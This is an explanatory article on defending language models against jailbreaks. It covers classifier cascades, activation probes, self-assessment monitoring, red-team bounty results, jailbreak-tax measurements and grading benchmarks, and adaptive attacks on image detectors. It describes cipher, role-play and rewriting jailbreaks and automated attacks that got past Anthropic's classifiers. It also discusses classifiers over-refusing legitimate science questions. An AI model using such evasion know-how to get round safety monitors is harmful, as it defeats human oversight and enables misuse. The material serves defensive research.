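Four of the attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The extra time raises the attacker's cost, c in the earlier formula, but a universal jailbreak can be reused. Someone with one question would have to spend all 100 hours on it, while a group with 1,000 questions would spend an average of six minutes on each.

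### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the cheap one costs a third as much and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the total is

1/3 + 1/10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

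of the cost of using the expensive classifier on everything. Those are roughly the proportions in their system. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

The first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, can have many false positives because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Its false negatives matter more, since the second classifier never sees the conversations that the first one misses. An attacker can therefore get through by fooling either classifier. Incer and colleagues used the opposite arrangement for malware, where an alarm from either detector was enough to flag a program. To reduce misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected in earlier testing.

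Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. No single attack in the bounty program got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unprotected model's. But a footnote reports that experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results therefore show how well the cascade resisted the participants, and more capable attackers could do better.

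### Using the model's own calculations

The final system replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b)

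Here the a's are the activations, the w's and b are learned from examples, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The model calculates the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

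Harmful replies often start harmlessly, which makes the probe hard to train. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe to flag harmless openings whenever something harmful followed. The researchers instead gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

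A probe could make the tradeoff much harder for the attacker. A smaller classifier may be unable to decode a disguised request that the main model can, but a probe uses the main model's own activations, which may contain some trace of the request's meaning if the model has decoded it. Anthropic argues that attackers will find these internal signals much harder to manipulate than the model's final output.

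So far, the probe has been tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming. It did almost as well as the larger of two separate classifiers, and combining it with that classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so a disguise that gets past the classifier is less likely to get past the probe too. But these attacks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do by designing a disguise against the probe.

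In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a separate classifier, and the system used a weighted average of their two scores to determine whether to block the exchange. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight questions.

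| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Added computing (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one discovered vulnerability is too few to show that it is harder to break than the cascade. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, so comparisons with the first two are rough. The savings in computing are much clearer, as the final system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing and adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

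### Who gets refused

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but the two figures come from different tests. Sharma and colleagues measured the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, using rules about chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, though the final system refused slightly more than the two designs immediately before it.

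An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users the filtering affects most. Chemists and biologists often ask a chatbot questions that resemble questions about weapons, while most people never do. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

This became a practical problem with Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons, so researchers in those fields still face many of the false positives.

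### How much the disguise costs the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax, or lost accuracy, of two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the reply. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. The model got 74.2% right when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, so it lost 56% and 34% of its normal accuracy. Under the more damaging attack, it did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

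Either loss could be serious for a non-expert trying to follow a long procedure. Answers that are wrong half the time may be worse than no answers if the person can't tell which ones are wrong. The test used harmless multiple-choice questions, though, so it measured how much the disguise interfered with scientific reasoning, not how useful jailbroken instructions would be.

Two attacks of the same general type left the model with accuracies almost 17 percentage points apart, which Cunningham and colleagues took as a warning. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the particular disguise used to get past the filters, so a defender can't count on a fixed loss, and an attacker can look for a disguise that does less damage. The average accuracy under the two attacks was about 41%, but an attacker who knew both would use the one that gave 49%, and might later find a better one.

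*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, and that one automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Later safeguards

Automation also makes the hours reported in red-teaming results a less reliable guide to how much effort an attacker needs. In November 2026, an automated system built by Anthropic found more severe jailbreaks than human testers had in 23 of 24 biology tests, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西. A defender can use such a system to find weaknesses before attackers do, but attackers may build their own.

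Anthropic has extended its classifiers to new areas, including cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5, and added a check that runs after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude is given a short instruction to assess the conversation it has just had. Claude reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The model that answered the request also assesses it, so the check doesn't depend on a smaller model being able to interpret a disguised request.

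On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. The false positive rate was 1%, which would be high for a filter that refuses requests but is more tolerable in one that selects conversations for further review. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how much misuse both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed. Self-assessment makes repeated use of a jailbreak riskier for the attacker, though it doesn't take back an answer the model has already given.

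## Measuring how much usefulness a jailbreak loses

To find out how much a safeguard hurts the attacker, a defender has to measure the usefulness of the answers that get through, which is u in the formula V × u × p − c. Many early jailbreak studies only counted the answers that weren't refusals. Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that this greatly exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked. One earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and it printed the opening of what looked like instructions for making a bomb. Souly and colleagues repeated the test and read the replies in full. Most were empty or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

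### Grading the answers

StrongREJECT, the benchmark they built, consists of 313 forbidden questions and an automated grader. The grader is a language model that reads a question and its answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. An answer that doesn't refuse but rates 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375. The older method would have counted this answer as a complete success.

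To test the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and treated each answer's median rating as the correct score. They also scored the same answers with several automated methods. In the last column of the table, 1 means that a method ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as the human raters, and −1 means that it ranked them in the reverse order.

| Method | Average overstatement, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Agreement on ranking |
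|---|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| Asking a language model whether the answer is a refusal | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| OpenAI's filter for harmful text | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Scoring answers by searching for refusal phrases overrated them by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a defender who used it to prioritize fixes might have started with the least useful jailbreak.

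Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable. This can't be tested directly on a model with ordinary safety training, because a poor answer to a forbidden question may result from that training as well as from lost capability. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. They also tested GPT-4o by applying the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

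Part of this pattern may come from counting refusals by searching for refusal phrases. A model that can't write a coherent sentence won't write a coherent refusal either, so a jailbreak that garbles the output would seem both very effective at preventing refusals and very damaging to the model's usefulness.

Attackers can also beat the average result by trying many jailbreaks. Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly, but someone who tried them all on each question and kept the best answer would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models with ordinary safety training. They would need a way to recognize the best answer, which a non-expert may not have.

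### Convincing but wrong

StrongREJECT's grader rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is true. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested several graders on 154 answers in which models had responded to harmful requests with deliberately wrong information instead of refusing. StrongREJECT's grader, running on a newer language model, counted 95.5% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. When the same model judged them using a simpler prompt, it counted 57.8% as successful.

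Their own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web searches, and judges whether the steps are in a usable order. It passed 42.2% of the 154 wrong answers, or 18.2% when a different language model was the judge. Nobody checked the answers individually, so some may have been accurate.

Most jailbreak benchmark requests that lead to step-by-step answers ask how to do something, so the order of the steps matters too. Wu and colleagues took 137 harmless procedures from wikiHow and reordered them so that at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT's grader rejected only 1.5% of the reordered procedures that it had accepted in their original order, while SEAV rejected 61%.

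SEAV rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers that three public benchmarks had labeled as successful jailbreaks, and none from a fourth. Each sample contained only 49 to 77 answers, and the percentages measure disagreement with the earlier labels, which could be right in some cases. On a separate set of 262 answers, SEAV matched human labels 91.6% of the time, no better than StrongREJECT's 92.0%. The people who wrote those labels may also have had trouble telling a convincing answer from a correct one.

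SEAV can also pass instructions that are correct but too vague to follow, and it costs about $200 per thousand answers. Wu and colleagues point out that attackers could use any accurate grader to find out which of their jailbreaks produce usable answers.

### Harmless questions with known answers

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided having to grade harmful answers. They made models refuse harmless questions, used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway, and checked the answers against a key. They defined the jailbreak tax as

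jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is the model's score before it was trained to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions the jailbroken model answers. It excludes refusals because a refusal shows that the jailbreak failed but doesn't measure the quality of the answers the jailbreak gets.

For example, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally got 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems right. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 600 out of 1,000 problems and 282 of those answers are correct. Its jailbroken accuracy is 282 / 600, or 47%, and the tax is

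(93.9 − 47) / 93.9 ≈ 50%

If the 400 refusals counted as wrong answers, accuracy would be 28.2% and the loss would be 70%. (The losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4 use the same kind of ratio.)

Leaving out refusals separates answer quality from the attack's success rate, but it makes the comparison slightly uneven, because normal accuracy covers every question while jailbroken accuracy covers only the ones the model answered. If those questions are easier than the rest, the measured tax will be too low.

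The question format also limits how high the tax can go. A model that guesses among four choices still gets about 25% right. If its normal accuracy is 79.2%, as Llama 3.1 70B's was on a set of biology questions, pure guessing gives a tax of only 68%. Guessing rarely solves a math problem without answer choices, so the tax there can approach 100%.

### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

Nikolić and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, 1,000 grade-school math problems, and some harder math competition problems. They used three methods to make models refuse to answer these questions.

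The simplest way to make the models refuse was to tell them not to answer questions on the topic in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems. Training two of the Llama models on examples of refusals produced refusal rates of about 95%.

The remaining method relied on a model's existing safety training. A language model rewrote the math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking instead of apples, while keeping the numbers and the logic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these. Rewriting could have made the problems harder, so the researchers also produced versions about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the fantasy version.

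They then tried eight attacks. Adding an instruction that cancelled the ban and retraining the model to answer again were mainly for comparison. The other six were filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, translating the question, two automated searches for text that triggers compliance, and two methods in which a second language model rewrites the prompt.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Cancelling the ban didn't reduce Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy, so teaching the model to refuse hadn't damaged its abilities. Retraining the model or filling its prompt with examples reduced accuracy only slightly. One of the rewriting methods removed 91% of the model's accuracy on grade-school math, so it solved only about 8% of the problems.

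Souly and colleagues had found that the same rewriting method was among the most effective jailbreaks they tested. The two results may be compatible, because their grader rewarded detailed and convincing answers, while a math problem has one right answer. A rewritten question can still get a fluent reply on roughly the right subject, but if the rewriting changes or drops a number in a math problem, the answer will be wrong. To try to prevent this, Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version that told the second model not to change the question itself.

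Wrong answers were sometimes hard to recognize. In one problem, which the researchers had reworded to be about smuggling, the correct answer was a difference of 20 kilograms. The jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but made a mistake in an intermediate step and arrived at 7.

An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax. Some jailbreaks got through about equally often but differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. In one test on the largest Llama model, the most successful attacks tended to reduce accuracy the most. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two rewriting methods got answers more than 99% of the time but reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Harder problems didn't bring a higher tax. The attack with the highest tax removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but even more on grade-school math.

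Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, comparing Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Normal accuracy rose with size, from 69.5% to 82.8% on biology and from 82.1% to 95.1% on math, but the jailbreak tax stayed about as high for most attacks.

### Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6

A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most from people paid or invited to attack the company's safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and sometimes the reply, and the rest used methods such as role-play and misleading instructions. The questions were harmless and came from five multiple-choice tests of biology and general science.

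They ran each jailbreak with ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would look for the prompt that works best. They calculated normal accuracy the same way. Their formula is the same as the one for the jailbreak tax, except that accuracy covers all questions, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could reason at maximum length before answering. The averages for the models in between can be calculated from the accuracies Zhu and colleagues published. The last two columns show accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions Cunningham and colleagues used.

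| Model | Average loss over five tests | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 70.2% | 51.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 74.2% | 56.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 85.9% | 70.9% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 7.7% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

An attacker cares about how much accuracy remains after a jailbreak, as well as the share lost. On every test, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning did better under the average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Even if both models had lost the same share of their accuracy, the attacker would have gained from using the stronger one.

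Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest automated attack in the study. Other attacks did face a tradeoff. The more successful ciphers got between 52% and 92% of requests past Anthropic's classifier on 25 harmful biology questions, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got through, so the averages in the table include many attacks that the classifier already stops.

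### Reasoning, recall and long tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on the test that required more reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning each test involved, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's accuracy without a jailbreak when it answered immediately and when it could work through the question first. Working through the question raised accuracy by an average of about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on the questions about weapons-related biology, which mostly test recall. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology questions.

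Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that every longer jailbreak reduced accuracy more than every shorter one. This gives some support to the idea that a filter can worsen an attacker's answers by forcing the attacker to disguise requests more elaborately.

All of these questions needed only a single answer. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology tasks to an agent, a model that works through many steps, uses tools and hands parts of the job to copies of itself. The model was a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse. Nine jailbreaks lowered its average score by 40% from 58.6%, compared with a loss of 8% to 15% for the same model on the single-answer tests. On the agent tasks, one simple cipher lowered the score by less than 2%, while the most damaging jailbreak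 lowered it by about 76%.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors may build up over many steps, though they didn't test this. Suppose a task has ten steps and a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each one right from 95% to 90%. If the errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the chance of completing it falls from 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, to 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%. A relative drop of about 5% in the success rate of each step therefore cuts the chance of completing the task by about 42%.

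The 40% figure is rough, because each condition had only 30 tasks and the agents didn't keep to their ciphers. Depending on the cipher, they wrote between about a quarter and three quarters of their turns in plain text, which a monitor would probably have caught. An agent that stayed in cipher might do worse, but an attacker who put more work into adapting the jailbreaks might lose less usefulness.

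### Why the two results differ

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax did not fall as models grew, while Zhu and colleagues found that it fell steeply. Their experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models used to test the effect of capability | Llama 3.1, three sizes | Claude, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Normal accuracy on weapons-related biology | 69.5% to 82.8% | 82.2% to 89.9% |
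| Attacks | Eight, none using ciphers | 28, of which 19 used ciphers |
| Prompts that rewrite each question with a second model | Yes | No |
| Best result from ten ways of prompting | No | Yes |
| Refusals | Left out | Counted as wrong |

Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which makes the loss larger, yet they found smaller losses. The difference in how the studies counted refusals therefore can't explain why their results disagree.

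The range of capability could explain more. On weapons-related biology, the only kind of question both studies used, the largest Llama model did about as well as Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on those questions, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 2%. The tax may therefore start to fall at a level of capability that none of the Llama models reached. But one test is a narrow basis for comparing two families of models, and the Llama models improved by 13 percentage points on it without any clear drop in the tax.

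The choice of attacks probably matters too, because a stronger model can decode ciphers that defeat a weaker one. Zhu and colleagues examined answers from three of the models and found that decoding success was closely associated with accuracy, and that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Two thirds of the jailbreaks in their study relied on ciphers, so a large improvement in stronger models was likely. The later study did not include the rewriting attacks that did the most damage in the earlier one. If the second model loses part of the question while rewriting it, even a very capable target model can't recover that part.

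However, ciphers don't account for the whole fall. The role-play and misleading-instruction attacks in the later study reduced Haiku 4.5's performance considerably, but reduced every stronger model's performance by less than 10%.

Extra reasoning explains only a small part of the fall. Most of it, from 33.1% to 11.4%, appears before the last row of the table, without maximum reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, maximum reasoning did cut Opus 4.6's loss from about 17% to 6%. On a test about planning gene cloning, the loss rose from 17% to 25% because normal accuracy improved more (from 75.8% to 97.0%) than jailbroken accuracy (from 62.7% to 73.2%). An attacker can therefore get better answers even when the loss grows.

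Taking the best of ten prompts has a less certain effect, because the tax depends on both jailbroken and normal accuracy, and a good prompt raises both. Zhu and colleagues report that using a single prompt would have lowered jailbroken accuracy by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer directly, while the strongest models gained more from elaborate instructions. Choosing the best prompt may therefore have helped the stronger models more and made losses appear to fall more steeply with capability. It can't be the only cause of the low losses, since Haiku 4.5 was tested with the same ten prompts and still lost a third of its accuracy.

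Choosing the best score after seeing the results also favors lucky scores, especially on short tests. The normal accuracies published for the cloning test are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests it had only 33 questions. If so, one lucky guess would raise a score by about three percentage points. A real attacker with a harmful question has no answer key and couldn't choose the best prompt so precisely, although practicing on harmless questions would help.

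The remaining possible explanation is the difference between model families. Claude and Llama models are trained differently, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude. They expect the trend to hold for other companies' models but give no measurements. Nikolić and colleagues did include one Claude model, but they used a different test for it and didn't compare it with a stronger version. The most direct way to settle the matter would be to run both sets of attacks on the same weak and strong models from several companies and score the results the same way.

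### Leaving the loss out of a safety case

Before releasing a powerful model, some developers write a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptably low. They might argue that a jailbreak damages the model's answers too much for them to be of much use in building a weapon. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this argument, and say a risk assessment should assume a jailbroken model keeps its full abilities unless someone has tested that model with the specific jailbreak and task.

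This advice applies even if some jailbreaks make a model less accurate, because attackers can choose among jailbreaks and both studies found some that reduce accuracy only slightly. The losses on agent tasks may turn out to be large and lasting, but one preliminary experiment is not enough evidence for a safety case.

Both studies are limited because they used harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues assume that the loss carries over to harmful questions. The loss could be larger there if a model gives deliberately wrong answers, as the models that supplied the 154 answers for Wu and colleagues did. These tests would miss that effect because there is no reason to expect a model to do this on ordinary biology questions. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Researchers could then compare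 answers to harmful questions with and without a jailbreak, at least in fields such as cybersecurity where they can check the results.

No one appears to have published these measurements for models released since May 2026. The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested several newer models that summer, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, but it didn't measure whether the answers were accurate. Its automated graders checked whether an answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained the expected kinds of detail. The staff who checked the graders were experts in red-teaming, not in weapons. For technical questions, they accepted an answer if it was specific enough for a subject expert to judge its accuracy, whether or not it was correct.

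The leaderboard's report cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. This overstates their results, which still include a 25% loss on the cloning test and a 40% loss on the agent tasks. A better argument for the report's rankings is that the team found dozens of universal jailbreaks for some models and none for others, a gap too wide for differences in accuracy to reverse. The team plans to add more capability tests in later editions.

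## Testing whether the attacker's two goals really conflict

Measurements like those of the jailbreak tax cover only the attacks that somebody has tried. A defender who relies on such a loss of usefulness makes the stronger assumption that no attack can get through without it. A detector for altered images, published in 2019, shows how easily a defender can mistake a result about the attacks already tried for one about all possible attacks.

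### A detector built on two checks

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a photo by changing its pixels slightly. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to detect these examples with two checks that natural photos usually pass.

The first check adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the classifier's predictions change too much. The second measures how close the image is to a decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. The detector runs its own attack on the image, changing it step by step until the label switches, and rejects the image if this takes too many steps.

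A photo can lie close to a boundary and still withstand noise, because an image can change in a huge number of directions and few of them lead to a nearby boundary. Suppose a photo consists of 150,000 numbers and the noise shifts each by about 0.1. The noise moves the photo a total distance of about 0.1 × √150,000, or 39, but typically only about 0.1 in any one direction. If the nearest boundary is 1 unit away, the noise is very unlikely to carry the photo across it, while an attack can cross it by moving the photo just over 1 unit straight toward it.

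An attacker should find it harder to get an altered photo past both checks. If the attacker moves the photo only just across a boundary, noise can easily move it back to the correct label. If the attacker moves it further so that it withstands noise, it may end up too far from any boundary and fail the second check.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Their simulated attacker knew every detail of the detector and tried to fool the classifier and pass the checks at the same time. The table shows the share of altered photos the detector caught in one set of tests as the attacker's search took larger steps. In each row, the detector wrongly rejected 20% of natural photos.

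| Check | Small steps | Medium steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise check alone | 59% | 13% | 7% |
| Boundary check alone, for a chosen wrong label | 21% | 65% | 72% |
| All checks together | 49% | 49% | 61% |

As the attacker got better at passing the noise check, the boundary check caught more of the altered photos. The combined detector caught at least 49% in all six versions of the attack, while an earlier detector caught almost none at the same false positive rate. Yu and colleagues also tracked the attack's progress on each goal and found that it succeeded at passing the noise check but improved too little on the boundary check. They concluded that the two goals were "mutually exclusive" for an attacker, meaning that improving on one made the other worse.

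They described the detector as a significant hurdle but didn't claim it was unbeatable. They acknowledged that it had many false positives and was slow, taking about five seconds per natural photo.

### The images that passed both

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested the detector in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They found altered images that withstood noise and were still close enough to a boundary to pass. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and to below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught none of the altered images, even though the attacker kept to the original test's limits on changing pixels.

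The original attack had failed partly because of how it searched. It combined four goals in one formula, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the goal of fooling the classifier had outweighed the others. They also noticed that two standard attacks, which usually perform within a few percentage points of each other, had success rates of 8.5% and 32% in one setting. They traced this gap to a step missing from the attack's code. At least some of the apparent conflict may therefore have come from a poor search.

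The detector's boundary check lacked the same step, and Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with it. They left open whether a corrected version would withstand attack. Their result shows that the published detector fails and refutes the argument for it, but doesn't show that every detector using these two checks would fail.

This defense was one of thirteen in the study, all from leading machine-learning conferences. The study's attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, even though nearly all of the original papers had tested against an adaptive attacker. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. So an evaluator can't assume a defense is sound just because its designers tried an adaptive attack. The study recommends simple attacks, because when a complicated one fails, it is hard to tell whether the defense is strong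 or the attack is flawed.

### Two regions that barely overlap

The attacker needs an altered image that both withstands noise and is close enough to a boundary. If a search finds images that meet either condition but none that meet both, images that meet both may be rare or may lie where the search didn't look. There may also be no such images, but failing to find one doesn't prove that.

Suppose an attacker can choose from a million inputs, of which 100,000 pass one check and 100,000 pass the other. If the checks were unrelated, about 10,000 inputs would pass both. If only 10 pass both, the conflict is statistically very strong, because an input that passes one check is a thousand times less likely than average to pass the other.

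An evaluator who tries 10,000 of these inputs at random will find about 1,000 that pass each check. The chance of finding none that pass both is about 90%, so the two goals will probably appear to conflict perfectly. An attacker who finds one of the 10 inputs that pass both faces no tradeoff, and may be able to reuse or share it.

The regions can't overlap if the conflict follows from the structure of the detector. For example, no additive attack can get a flagged program past a monotone classifier, so a longer or cleverer search wouldn't find one.

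### Writing down the claim

An evaluator should begin by stating the conflict as a claim that a single example could disprove:

no input x in S meets both goal A and goal B

S is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce. The evaluator has to define it carefully, because a claim can be true of one set and false of another. In the image example, natural photos routinely pass both checks, so the claim that the checks exclude each other is false for images in general. It has to be about altered photos that the classifier mislabels and that stay within the limit on pixel changes.

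The original results already showed that the claim, stated this way, was false. If the detector caught 49% of the altered photos, the other 51% passed every check. At most, those results supported the weaker claim that for about half of the photos, no altered version would both fool the classifier and get past the detector. Tramèr and colleagues then found versions that did both for more than 99% of the ImageNet photos.

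In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also ask for "specific, testable claims". They think a complete claim includes the accuracy the defense keeps, how much the attacker may change the input, and what the attacker knows. For a language model, a defender might claim that no jailbreak gets past a particular filter while keeping at least 90% of the model's normal accuracy. An attack like the automated one Zhu and colleagues reported, which got past Anthropic's classifier with almost no loss of accuracy, would disprove this claim.

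### Looking for a proof

The next step is to look for a proof, which would make it unnecessary to search for counterexamples within the set S. Some image detectors come with a mathematical guarantee that, for certain photos, no sufficiently small change can both fool the classifier and escape detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, cites a guarantee that covers 37% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel can change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. It does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change.

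If there is no proof, an evaluator can still check whether the claim would imply something implausible. Tramèr proved that anyone with a reliable detector could use it to build a reliable classifier, which researchers have found very hard to do. Suppose that a detector correctly labels a photo x, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. An attacker now changes x into x′, which is at most ε/2 away. The new classifier works as follows:

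1. If the detector accepts x′, use the label it gives.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search for any image z within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and use the label it gives z.

Such an image always exists, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any z that the search finds is also close to the original photo:

distance from x to z ≤ distance from x to x′ + distance from x′ to z ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

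The detector must therefore give z the correct label. The search could be impractically slow, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit reliable classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. So if a detector implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, the detector is probably weaker than its designers think.

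He applied this to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best available. For example, one implied at least 75% accuracy against changes that reduced the best known classifier to 30%. Another set of results covered changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different one, so an attacker could often just replace one digit with another.

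The detector built by Yu and colleagues was also among the 12, but its results implied an accuracy of at least 7%, only slightly above the best classifier's 5%. The gap was small partly because the detector missed half of the attacks and had many false positives. This check can expose extravagant claims, but a false claim can still pass if it is modest enough.

### When a search fails

Without a proof that the attacker's two goals conflict, the evaluator has to search for an input that achieves both. A failed search is weak evidence of a conflict because a defense can block one way of searching without removing such inputs.

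Athalye and colleagues showed that many image defenses block an attack without eliminating the images that fool the classifier. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which indicates which small pixel changes would increase the classifier's error fastest. Some defenses make the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or rounding the pixel values. The attack then fails, but another method could still find images that fool the classifier.

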